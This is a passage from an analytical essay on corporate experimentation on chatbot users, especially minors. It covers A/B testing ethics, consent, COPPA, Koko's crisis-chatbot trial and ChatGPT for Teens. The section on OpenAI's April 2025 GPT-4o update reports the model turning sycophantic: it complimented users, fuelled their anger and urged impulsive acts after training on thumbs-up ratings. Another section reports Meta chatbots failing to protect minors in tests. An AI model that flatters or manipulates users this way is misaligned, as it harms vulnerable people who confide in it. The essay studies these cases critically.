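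James Grimmelmann, who with a colleague asked Maryland's attorney general to act against Facebook, has warned of "IRB laundering", in which academics avoid ethics review by working with a company. In *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* (2023), Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues add that companies' own tests rarely undergo ethics review. Cornell's decision illustrates Kass and Faden's complaint. If the university had run the same test itself, its board would presumably have had to review it, even though the test would have affected users in the same way.

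### The A/B illusion

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and lawyer, thought much of the outrage was misguided. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), she called the mistake the "A/B illusion". People will often let an organisation impose either policy A or policy B on everyone, but object if it randomly gives half of them A and half of them B to find out which is better. This is odd, because nobody in the test receives anything they would have objected to otherwise.

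Meyer, in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, gives the example of a chief executive who wants employees to save more for retirement. She suspects they will if their annual letter tells them what colleagues of the same age are saving. If she sends the new letter to everyone and savings rise, she won't know whether the letter was the cause. She can find out by sending it to a random half of the employees, but some may then feel like guinea pigs.

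Facebook's ordinary feed was also an untested policy, and the evidence on whether it made people unhappy was contradictory. Meyer argues that a company that ignored such evidence would be shirking its responsibility and exploiting its users. This seems right, since a careful test is better than a guess when a company suspects that its product is hurting people.

An experiment by Pearson, an education company, is closer to children's use of chatbots. Pearson randomly gave students at different schools one of three versions of its mathematics and computing software. Two versions showed encouraging messages and one did not. Critics condemned the test, though apparently nobody had complained about the earlier software, which offered no encouragement. The students who saw no messages attempted more problems. If Pearson had followed its instincts and added messages for everyone, it might have made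 the software worse without anybody objecting.

Meyer limits her argument to low-risk tests of how a practice affects the people subject to it, where asking for consent would spoil the result. She thinks the Facebook and Cornell researchers should have sought outside review voluntarily and told the users afterwards. She also thinks a company that finds something important but changes nothing may have to publish the result, so that its customers can decide whether to stay.

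### Whether people dislike the test itself

Meyer, Heck and colleagues looked for the illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 participants, reported in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019). Each participant read a short story about a decision and rated how appropriate the decision was, from 1 to 5. In one story, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps that prevent deadly infections. Some participants read that the director printed the steps on every doctor's badge, some that the director put them on posters, and some that the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other to see which worked better. The average rating was 3.93 for the badge and 4.35 for the poster, but 2.74 for the test.

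The stories covered nine subjects, including self-driving cars, pensions and poverty relief. The effect was usually smaller outside medicine, averaging 0.44 standard deviations in six subjects, and it did not appear for basic income. Health professionals disliked the tests about as much as other people did. In four of the studies, the researchers also sorted people's reasons. Although none of the stories mentioned consent, about 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy for everyone.

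Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) thought this result was largely a statistical artefact. In *Experimentation Aversion*, they imagine a choice between a dessert with dairy and one with peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30%. An experiment that hands out the two desserts at random is unacceptable to 60%, even if nobody minds experiments. The fair comparison is therefore between each person's rating of the experiment and their rating of the policy they like less.

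Participants in the 2019 studies had rated only one option each, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate these pairs of ratings. In the seven scenarios they re-analysed, the tests scored 3.48, almost the same as the 3.44 for the less popular policies. They also criticised the other two scenarios. In one, the hospital director has two cheap ways to prevent deadly infections but gives each patient only one of them, for no stated reason. In six studies of their own, published as *Critical Condition*, they found that people accepted a company's experiment if they accepted the policies in it, even when the experiment involved deception or a lack of consent.

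Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) then used the stricter comparison in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, asking 1,955 people to rate both policies and the test. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the test below even the policy they liked less. About 24% objected to the test but to neither policy. But while 44% ranked the test as the worst option, 37% ranked it as the best.

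Panagiotis Mitkidis, Christian Elbæk and Nina Mazar tested whether experiment aversion was real and concluded that it was neither robust nor general, according to Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the team's direct repeat of an earlier study had reproduced the effect. They said the team's six other studies had not, but that these had changed so many details at once that nobody could tell which change mattered.

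Some people evidently dislike a test comparing two things they would accept, but how many depends a lot on the scenario. None of the nine topics was a chatbot or a product for children, so the studies don't show how parents would react to a trial of one. They also don't show which of two inconsistent judgements is mistaken. Someone who objects to the test but accepts the untested policy could become consistent by accepting the test, as Meyer hopes, or by objecting to the policy as well. When the policy is a new chatbot for children, objecting to both may be more sensible.

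### A release with no comparison group

Meyer's argument implies that a company that releases a chatbot to all teenagers at once may expose more of them to harm than it would in a controlled trial, and may learn less.

Suppose a company has 10 million teenage users and wants its chatbot to remember everything they have told it. Suppose also that the feature would raise the share of them who feel severely lonely from 10% to 12% within six months, though nobody knows this yet. If the company gives the feature to everyone, 200,000 more teenagers become severely lonely. The company may not notice. Even if it surveys its users and sees the rise, it can't easily tell whether the cause was the new feature, the exam season or something else.

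Now suppose the company first gives the feature to 10,000 teenagers and compares them with 10,000 who don't have it. After six months, about 1,200 in the first group and 1,000 in the second feel severely lonely. If the feature made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 trials. The company has learned how the feature affects loneliness, with about 200 more teenagers severely lonely rather than 200,000. It would still have to watch for rarer harms after a wider release.

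Organisations often have reasons to skip this step. According to *Strengthening research preparedness for crises*, Norwegian government agencies found it easier to roll out programmes of uncertain effect on a large scale than to introduce them gradually so that researchers could study them. One reason was that politicians wanted to show they could act. AI companies also face competition, and a company that publishes an unwelcome result may attract the kind of criticism Facebook did. Meyer and colleagues worry that such reactions will lead organisations to give up testing or do it in secret.

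Randomisation can also seem unfair in itself. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* discusses trials in Kenya and South Africa that gave money to poor people chosen at random. Some of those left out thought this unfair. It is hard to justify giving money to only one of two equally poor households, because both would clearly benefit. This objection has less force against a trial of an unproven chatbot feature, since the teenagers who go without it may be better off.

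### Acceptable options and honest questions

The argument so far has assumed that both options in a test are acceptable, but often at least one isn't. The dating site OkCupid told some pairs of users that they were good matches when it had calculated that they were bad ones. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that lying to customers about their matches would be objectionable as a policy for everyone, so it's unsurprising that people objected to it in an experiment. Similarly, it would be wrong to give lonely teenagers a chatbot that makes them feel guilty for ending a conversation, whether all of them got it or a random half.

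Whether a trial is acceptable also depends on the alternatives. The A/B argument compares a test with imposing A or B on everyone, as though the company had no other choice. Krugman's defence of the Willowbrook experiments had the same weakness. A company can usually leave its existing product unchanged, try a new feature on adults first, or offer children a more limited version. A trial may be far better than a universal release but still worse than any of these options.

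The argument also works only if the company is trying to learn about its users' welfare. Polonioli and colleagues describe a typical A/B test, in which an imaginary social network wants more advertising revenue and so measures how many "likes" people give. The test would not reveal whether the winning version made people miserable. The Facebook study is a borderline case. The researchers discussed the results in terms of emotion and public health, but they also described the study as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging. They found that people wrote about 3% fewer words when the feed hid positive posts. A company could use that finding to keep people posting without caring how they felt.

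The law professor Ryan Calo responded to Meyer's op-ed that firms sometimes experiment to extract more money from their customers. Meyer agreed that her argument doesn't cover such tests. This is a large exception, because many of the tests companies run measure clicks, sales or time spent.

A committee that judged these tests one at a time might find little wrong with any of them. Suppose a chatbot company tries many small changes and keeps those that lengthen the average conversation by 1%. Each test is probably harmless. But after a hundred such changes, conversations would be about 2.7 times as long, and the company would have built a product that is hard to stop using, without running a risky experiment. Polonioli and colleagues suspect that companies adopted many manipulative designs, known as dark patterns, after tests of this kind. They suggest adding ethical limits to the business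 measures companies already watch. A company with a chatbot for teenagers could reject any change that made them lonelier or reduced their sleep, however much it increased use.

### Whether the argument applies to children

The treatment of children with cancer is the best evidence that it can. Kass and Faden note that almost all of them are treated in clinical trials, so joining a trial is itself the standard of care. Doctors learn from each group of children how to treat the next. But these children are seriously ill and need some treatment, and their doctors measure whether they survive. Their parents also give permission, and a review board has approved the trial. A test comparing how long healthy 14-year-olds talk to two versions of a chatbot has little in common with these trials apart from randomisation.

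Meyer's defence of testing without consent is also weaker for children. She writes that when people aren't asked to weigh the risks themselves, for instance because they "are not competent adults", others with less of a stake in the study than the researchers should examine the plan. By that reasoning, a company shouldn't be the only judge of whether an unannounced test on children is safe.

The harder problem is that Subpart D limits the risk to each child, but the case for trials depends on the total number of people harmed. In the long-memory chatbot example, a trial would make 200 more teenagers lonely, and a full release would make 200,000 more lonely. Either way, each teenager who gets the feature faces the same added risk of 2%. If a review board thought this was more than minimal risk and the feature offered healthy teenagers no direct benefit, it could not approve the trial, however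 useful the knowledge. The company could still release the feature to all 10 million without asking a board.

Meyer's demand for consistency explains why this result is strange, but we could remove the inconsistency either by relaxing the limit on trials or by applying a similar limit to releases. The National Commission allowed only small risks to children for the benefit of others because children cannot volunteer. That reason applies equally to a feature that a company releases for its own profit. If a feature is too risky to test on 10,000 children whose parents have agreed, it is surely too risky to give to 10 million whose parents may not know about it.

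If protection followed risk, someone would have to estimate the risk before launch, which is much harder than checking whether an activity counts as research. Companies have an interest in low estimates, and van de Poel argues that early estimates of a new technology's risks are often wrong. A company that doesn't know how a feature affects children can't justify calling the risk minimal, but it could test the feature on adults first.

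## What AI companies test on users and learn from them

The three views differ partly on a factual question, which is whether AI companies study their users as investigators or just hear from them as sellers hear from customers. Companies use people's conversations and reactions in at least five ways, some of which look much more like research than others. The table lists them from least to most like research.

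| Activity | Is it systematic? | Does it aim at general knowledge? | Does it change what users experience? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixing reported faults | Usually not | No | Yes, once the fix arrives |
| Monitoring | Usually | Rarely | Not by itself |
| Training on conversations | Yes | Disputed | Yes, in later versions |
| Randomised comparison of versions | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, at once |
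| Published studies of users | Yes | Yes | Only if the study is an experiment |

Any decent seller fixes faults after complaints. Monitoring is more organised, but it finds only the problems a company looks for. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company later began searching for discussions of suicide. People who object to experiments on users are unlikely to want less of this monitoring, and van de Poel makes it one of his conditions.

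Training on conversations is harder to classify. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers refine it by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, and the developers score them and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some of the scores can come from users, who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Geoffrey Miller would call the resulting parameters generalizable knowledge, which seems a stretch because nobody can read a finding about people in them as they can in a journal. Still, users who click these buttons help decide how the chatbot will talk to everyone else.

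Companies usually run randomised comparisons for commercial reasons, but they can also learn about people from them. For example, a company that only wants to choose between two versions of a chatbot may find that people return more often to the one that praises them.

The table is not ordered by danger. An unpublished test can give thousands of people a chatbot with a different personality, whereas counting emotional conversations and publishing the total changes nothing for the people who had them. For users, the last column matters more than the one about general knowledge.

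### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one such test in unusual detail because the update that followed it went wrong. The update was to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024.

The April update combined several changes meant to help the model make better use of feedback, its memory of each user and more recent data. One change added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so training on the new score probably made the model agree more. The updated model complimented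 users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had three main kinds of evidence before it launched the update. Automated tests on prepared questions generally looked good. In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. Expert testers on OpenAI's staff also talked to the model, and some reported that it "felt" slightly off. None of the checks that could block a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few testers' impressions when the other results were good, and it chose to launch.

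The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the affair, mentioned that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

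OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to test for sycophancy and to let personality problems block a launch even when the A/B results were good. It also promised to sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first, in an "alpha" phase, and to explain even subtle updates to users. The company admitted that it had not fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

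OpenAI didn't need hundreds of millions of people to discover the danger of sycophancy. Its own published guidelines already discouraged it, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A defender of iterative deployment can point out that OpenAI noticed the fault within days and reversed it, which is faster than most recalls.

OpenAI had run a trial first, as Meyer would want, but the trial made the mistake more likely because the company measured whether people liked the new version rather than whether it was good for them. The company then expanded the release from a small group to everyone in two days, so it had little chance to catch problems it had missed in the small group before the new version reached everyone.

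### How engagement figured in the choice

OpenAI said it launched the update because of "positive signals" from the users who tried it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify one of those signals as the share of users who came back daily or weekly, which had become an important measure of success by April 2025. Early in 2023, OpenAI had hired an audience-measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial among colleagues who cared more about impressive research.

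OpenAI engineers built many candidates for the April update and picked the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. The company then tested these on some of its users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner had set up a discussion channel about HH's sycophancy before the launch. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a specific warning from the people whose job was to give one, but relied on its metrics instead.

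None of this proves that OpenAI chose HH *because* it brought people back. HH also did well on other measures, and a company spokesperson told the reporters that people return to a product they find useful. That is true, but the return rate can't distinguish useful from harmful use. It is the same for a student who comes back every night for help with algebra and a lonely person who comes back every night for reassurance.

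The withdrawal was also incomplete. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that it described as more balanced. Yet Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The reporters say that OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. ChatGPT's default model did not become noticeably less flattering until August, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o.

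Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 Turley told all employees that the safer version was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a memo that set a target of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Many businesses set such targets, but the staff who had to meet this one could also change the personality of a chatbot people confide in and measure within weeks which personality users came back to.

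### A consented trial beside an analysis of real conversations

In autumn 2024, a few months before HH, OpenAI had studied people's emotional reliance on ChatGPT much more scrupulously. It worked with researchers at the MIT Media Lab on two studies, a randomised trial and an analysis of what ordinary users were already doing.

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues recruited 2,539 adults in the United States, of whom 981 completed the trial. Participants got a special ChatGPT account, used it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and received $100 at the end. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions: text only, a voice with a reserved and professional manner, or a voice instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating". They also randomly assigned people to talk about personal matters,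 impersonal matters or anything they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

The version people were randomly assigned clearly affected how long they talked. Those with the captivating voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the professional voice and 4.4 for text, although the researchers had to estimate the time spent on text chats. The effects on well-being were small and mixed. Among people who used the chatbot for similar amounts of time, those with either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than those with text. This advantage faded with heavier use, and heavy users of the professional voice socialised less than heavy users of text. Because the version also affected how long people talked, comparisons that adjust for time don't isolate the effect of each voice.

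In the finding that drew most attention, people who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than those who used it less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But the study didn't randomly assign people to use it more, so people whose month was going badly may have talked to it more for that reason. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but there was no group that went without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out holidays or the season as the cause.

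The trial provides even less evidence about the people critics worry about most, such as a lonely 14-year-old who talks to a chatbot for three hours a night. On average, participants were 40 years old and used the chatbot for 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the required minimum. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day. About three-fifths of those who enrolled did not complete the study, and they may have differed from those who did.

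The other study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), looked at real use. Each day the researchers picked the 1,000 people who had sent the most messages in ChatGPT's advanced voice mode, followed these heavy users from then on, and compared them with a random sample of other voice users. Software labelled more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, requests for comfort and the use of pet names, and no employee read the conversations. The researchers also offered users a short, optional pop-up survey and received 4,076 replies.

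Most of these signs were very rare among most heavy users, often appearing in fewer than 1% of their conversations. In roughly the top tenth of these users, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. An average over all users would hide this group, as it might have hidden a similar group in the Facebook emotion study. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in their lives had drawn these people in. But unlike the trial, this study did find the people who rely on a chatbot most.

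### What each group was told

The participants knew they were in a trial and gave explicit informed consent to the analysis of their conversations. The consent form and every questionnaire listed sources of mental health support. An independent review board had approved the plan, and the researchers watched for extreme use during the trial.

The users in the larger analysis had much less protection than the participants in the trial. Phang and colleagues write that they followed OpenAI's data-use policy, and they describe no separate notice to the users whose conversations they labelled. Users who answered the pop-up survey knew about it, but the researchers also linked heavy users' answers to the labels on their conversations. The paper reports a board's approval only for the trial. OpenAI's staff analysed the real conversations, and the MIT researchers advised on the survey questions. This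 resembles how Facebook and Cornell divided their work, with the large difference that OpenAI's analysis did not change what users saw.

That difference probably justifies a lighter procedure, but not failing to tell users about the study. OpenAI could have told them in the same pop-up window without spoiling the results, since most of the conversations it wanted to examine were already over or would have happened anyway.

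Phang and colleagues also explain why they did not run their experiment on ordinary users. They believed that people should be "informed of and opt in to" any experiment on their emotional well-being, particularly one looking for psychological harm. That is a good principle, and it makes the A/B test of HH a few weeks after the studies appeared look odd. Both the trial and the A/B test compared chatbots with different manners. The trial's participants had agreed to take part, and the researchers checked whether they became lonelier. In its account of the A/B test, OpenAI mentions neither an invitation to take part nor any measure of well-being.

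OpenAI could reply that it was testing HH for product quality, not emotions, and that is a fair description of its intent. But if a company needed consent only when it looked for emotional harm, it would have a reason not to look. Another attraction of studying people on the platform, according to *Phang and colleagues*, is that the data cost the owner nothing to collect.

OpenAI has acted as an investigator towards its users at least some of the time, because it has deliberately tested different versions of a chatbot on them to compare the results and has published general findings about how users behave.

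### What the record shows about children

The evidence about minors is much thinner, and most of it comes from lawsuits and regulators. The best-documented warnings come from inside Meta. In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial that Meta lost, the court released some internal Meta emails obtained by the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex talking chatbots for minors*, the documents indicate that Mark Zuckerberg approved giving minors access to AI companions that safety staff had warned could engage in sexual interactions. The state alleges that Meta, driven by Zuckerberg, rejected its safety staff's recommendations. One side in the lawsuit chose these messages, but they were written at the time of the events.

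At the trial, the state also presented results from Meta's own tests. *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots* reports that in these tests the chatbots failed to protect minors from sexual exploitation nearly 70% of the time. In such tests, employees or contractors usually pose as children and write the messages. If Meta tested this way, the figure doesn't measure how often the chatbots failed real children.

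If Meta released AI companions to teenagers after such warnings, "experiment" may be too kind a word, because it suggests that the company was trying to find something out. On the state's account, Meta's staff had already described the danger, so the company didn't need to watch teenagers to discover it. Releasing the companions anyway would be closer to knowingly selling an unsafe product. The word would fit better if a company released a chatbot whose effects on teenagers nobody knew and then measured how they responded.

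In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to say whether they do this. In *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) cited as one reason reports that employees had warned their companies about releasing companion chatbots without doing enough to protect young users.

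The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave the companies 45 days to answer questions about their conduct since January 2022. Many of the questions are ones a review board would ask. The companies had to explain how they tested each product before release and whether they tested differently for different age groups. They also had to say which harms they looked for, who did the looking and with what qualifications, and which safety measures they considered and rejected, and why. Other questions covered the business, including any plans to make conversations longer or more frequent, monthly revenue from each age group, and how many minutes a day people in each age group spent with the product, including the heaviest 5% of users.

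These answers would do much to settle whether companies study children, but the public may see little of them. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct general studies, not to enforce a particular law, and it can report companies' confidential information only in aggregated or anonymous form. Such studies can also take years. An earlier one on social media and video services began with orders in December 2020 and ended with a report in September 2024. Lawsuits can bring out documents about a named company, but the company may resist handing them over. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reported that Torrez won access to Meta's chatbot records in November 2025 over the company's objection that it could not produce them in time.

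Companies say more about training, because privacy policies have to cover it. In 2025 Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University compared the policies of six large American developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Microsoft said that it did not train its language models on the data of under-18s, Google planned to use teenagers' data if they opted in, and Anthropic did not allow under-18s to hold accounts. OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, let a parent keep a teenager's conversations out of training, which implies that OpenAI may otherwise use them. Even a strict policy depends on the company knowing who is a child. If a 12-year-old claims to be 19, the company will normally treat the child's conversations as an adult's.

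It is less clear whether companies include minors in A/B tests. OpenAI said it tried the April update on a small number of users but did not give their ages. Teenagers were already using the same ChatGPT as adults, so OpenAI would have had to exclude them deliberately, which it may have done. The launch itself more likely reached teenagers, because OpenAI made the update the default in ChatGPT and mentioned no exception for them.

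### Disclosures that would settle the matter

A company could resolve most of this uncertainty without revealing how its models work. For each test that noticeably changes how a chatbot treats people, it could publish how many users took part, their ages, how the versions differed, what it measured and what it found. It could say whether it trains on under-18s' conversations by default, and what it does about conversations it has already trained on when it learns that an account belongs to a child. It could also publish the safety measures it tested and rejected. A company might reasonably delay some of this to keep competitors from learning about a feature before its launch, but that doesn't justify withholding the ages of the people in a test that ended a year ago.

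The answers could help either side. If a company showed that it leaves everyone it believes to be under 18 out of both training and tests of the chatbot's personality, critics could still object, as van de Poel would, that it releases products with unknown effects on children, but not that it uses children as a source of data for its next model. If the records instead showed that the company randomly assigned 15-year-olds to a warmer chatbot and counted how many came back the next day, it would be very hard to maintain that it was only selling them a product.

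## Whether users, parents and children have consented

Informed consent is meant to help someone decide whether to take part, whereas terms of service set the conditions of a deal and protect the company in court. A company that assigned 15-year-olds to a warmer chatbot would probably still say that the teenagers agreed to this when they signed up, much as Facebook's researchers said of the users in the emotion study.

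| Element | Informed consent to research | Typical terms of service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | The question the researchers want to answer | Broad aims, such as improving the service |
| Procedures | What will happen, for how long, and which parts are experimental | A right to change the product at any time |
| Risks | Foreseeable harms and discomforts | A warning that answers may be wrong |
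| Alternatives | Other treatments or courses open to the person | Usually nothing |
| Voluntariness | Refusing costs nothing the person was already entitled to | Refusing means going without the product |
| Withdrawal | At any time, without penalty | Closing the account, though trained models keep what they learned |

Accepting terms of service is enough consent for ordinary uses such as help with algebra. Treating that acceptance as consent to a later test is a problem, because nobody can weigh up a test that the company hasn't designed yet. The Common Rule bans consent forms that make people give up legal rights, but terms of service often limit what a customer can sue for.

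Hardly anyone reads the terms they accept. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 university students to join an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed clauses in the terms that let the network share their data with employers and take their first-born child as payment. Research participants don't understand everything they sign either. *Participants' Understanding of Informed Consent in Clinical Trials over Three Decades* (2015), a review of 103 studies by Nguyen Thanh Tam and colleagues, found that only about half of participants understood that chance would decide their treatment. But a researcher who learns that participants have misunderstood a trial has a duty to correct the misunderstanding, while a company can often enforce terms that it knows almost nobody read.

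### Koko's trial on young people at risk

Koko, a non-profit start-up that offers mental health support online, treated acceptance of its terms as consent to a randomised trial. Malwarebytes' *“Just awful” experiment points suicidal teens at chatbot* (2023) describes the trial, which in fact involved young adults aged 18 to 25. In August and September 2022, people who posted words such as "depression" on Discord, Facebook Messenger, Telegram or Tumblr were sent to Koko's chatbot. They were then randomly assigned to receive either the usual advice to call a crisis line or a one-minute exercise designed to help more.

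Before offering help, Koko showed people its privacy policy and terms, which mentioned that it might share anonymous data for research. Someone could read all of this and still not realise that they were in an experiment or that other people were getting a different response. The choice was also hardly free, since a person looking for help in a crisis has a strong reason to accept whatever terms they are shown.

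Rob Morris, one of Koko's founders, replied that review boards often excuse researchers from obtaining consent because asking can be impractical or even unethical. He has a point, since a long consent form might drive a suicidal person away, and both groups received some kind of crisis response. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan called the trial "completely, horribly unethical" because it tried unproven interventions on people who might be suicidal. But offering only a phone number may not work well either, and researchers need to find out whether it does.

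Morris's defence fails on procedural grounds. Under the Common Rule, a board may waive consent only after finding, among other things, that the risk is minimal and that the research would be impracticable without the waiver. The researchers classed their trial as "nonhuman subjects research", so nobody had to make those findings. That classification is hard to accept, because the researchers changed what people in distress saw in order to study the effect. Koko could have added two sentences saying that it was comparing two kinds of help and that anyone could have the crisis line's number. It could also have told people about the trial afterwards, when they were safer.

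### Who is able to agree

Better wording helps only people who can understand it and use it to decide. In *The Competency of Children and Adolescents to Make Informed Treatment Decisions* (1982), Lois Weithorn and Susan Campbell tested whether children can do this. They gave 96 healthy people, 24 each at ages 9, 14, 18 and 21, stories about patients who had to choose a treatment for conditions such as diabetes, epilepsy and depression. The 14-year-olds generally understood and reasoned about as well as the adults, though more of them turned down the recommended epilepsy drug, apparently because its side effects could spoil their looks. The 9-year-olds understood less but usually made sensible choices.

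In *Accuracy of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research* (2014), Irma Hein and colleagues interviewed 161 Dutch patients aged 6 to 18 whom doctors had invited to join real studies, and compared the results with experts' judgements of their competence. Most children under about 9.6 years were not competent to decide whether to join, while most over about 11.2 were.

In both studies, an adult had explained the choice carefully and the children could think about it calmly. Terms of service don't provide that kind of explanation, so the results give a company little support for letting 13-year-olds accept its terms. Laurence Steinberg and colleagues tested 935 people aged 10 to 30 for *Are Adolescents Less Mature Than Adults?* (2009). They found that general reasoning reached adult levels at about 16, while traits such as impulse control and resistance to peer pressure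 went on developing into the twenties. A 14-year-old may therefore understand that a chatbot can be hard to leave and still be unable to stop using it late at night.

Adults in psychiatric hospitals vary widely in their ability to make decisions, so a diagnosis doesn't settle whether someone can consent. Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum found in *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study* (1995) that about half of inpatients with schizophrenia did poorly on at least one measure of decision-making, compared with about a quarter of those with depression and an eighth of those with heart disease. In *Decisional Capacity for Informed Consent in Schizophrenia Research* (2000), William Carpenter and colleagues reported that 30 people with schizophrenia at first understood a proposed study less well than 24 healthy people, but caught up after extra teaching.

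There is less research on people in a suicidal crisis. They may understand every fact about a chatbot and still not care about a risk to a future they don't expect to have. The obvious precaution is to ask people about tests, data and emergency contacts when they are well, and not to enrol anyone in an experiment during a crisis.

### What the children's privacy rule covers

American law requires online companies to get parents' consent, but only for younger children and only for the handling of their data. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) applies to services aimed at children under 13 and to companies that actually know they are collecting data from such a child. Under the FTC's rule, these companies must get a parent's verifiable consent before they collect, use or disclose the child's personal information, for example through a signed form, a card payment or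 a video call.

The age limit was a compromise. The original bill would also have made websites notify the parents of 13- to 16-year-olds and let the parents object. Congress dropped that part after civil liberties groups warned that it could stop teenagers from looking up things they couldn't discuss at home. The "actual knowledge" standard is also a problem because a company with a general audience has fewer duties if it doesn't find out which users are under 13.

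The FTC amended its children's online privacy rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Parents must now give separate permission before a company discloses a child's data to others, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC explained that disclosing data to train AI is not integral. The amendments also added biometric data, such as voiceprints, to the personal information the rule covers, and forbade companies to keep children's information indefinitely.

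These are useful changes, but a parent who gives this permission has agreed to very little of what worries the critics. Suppose a company sells a talking bear for 6-year-olds. COPPA requires the company to tell parents that the bear records their child's voice, but not to say whether the child might come to prefer the bear to other children. If the bear worked without collecting any data, COPPA wouldn't require the company to ask for parents' permission at all.

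### ChatGPT for Teens

COPPA does not cover 15-year-olds, who are usually also too young to consent to research. The best-known attempt to deal with this age group is ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026. It is a set of restrictions and tools within the ordinary ChatGPT. Placing users in it automatically by age seems reasonable, because protecting people does not require their consent, and an adult whom OpenAI's software mistakes for a minor can verify their age to get out.

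The software doesn't reliably find children who have claimed to be adults. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds', then wrote as young adolescents, sending about 1,000 prompts over seven days about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT acknowledged in its replies that the user was 13, but OpenAI never moved the accounts into the teen version. The software's signals include topics, times of use and account age, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards — but Safety Gaps Remain* (2026), and OpenAI admits that the software makes mistakes.

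OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but the Institute, which is part of Common Sense Media, found that OpenAI doesn't check for this at sign-up. Parents are involved only if they open an account and link it to their child's. They can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off voice, images or memory, but they can't read the chats. The teenager must agree to the link and can end it at any time. Consumer Reports notes that OpenAI tells parents if the teenager ends the link, but that a teenager can also open a second account or use ChatGPT without logging in.

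The Institute writes that "parental control is not parental consent." Linking an account shows a parent which settings they can change, whereas consenting to a study means agreeing to it after hearing its purpose and risks. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky write that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or don't adopt them. OpenAI may also train its models on a teenager's conversations unless the teenager or a parent opts out.

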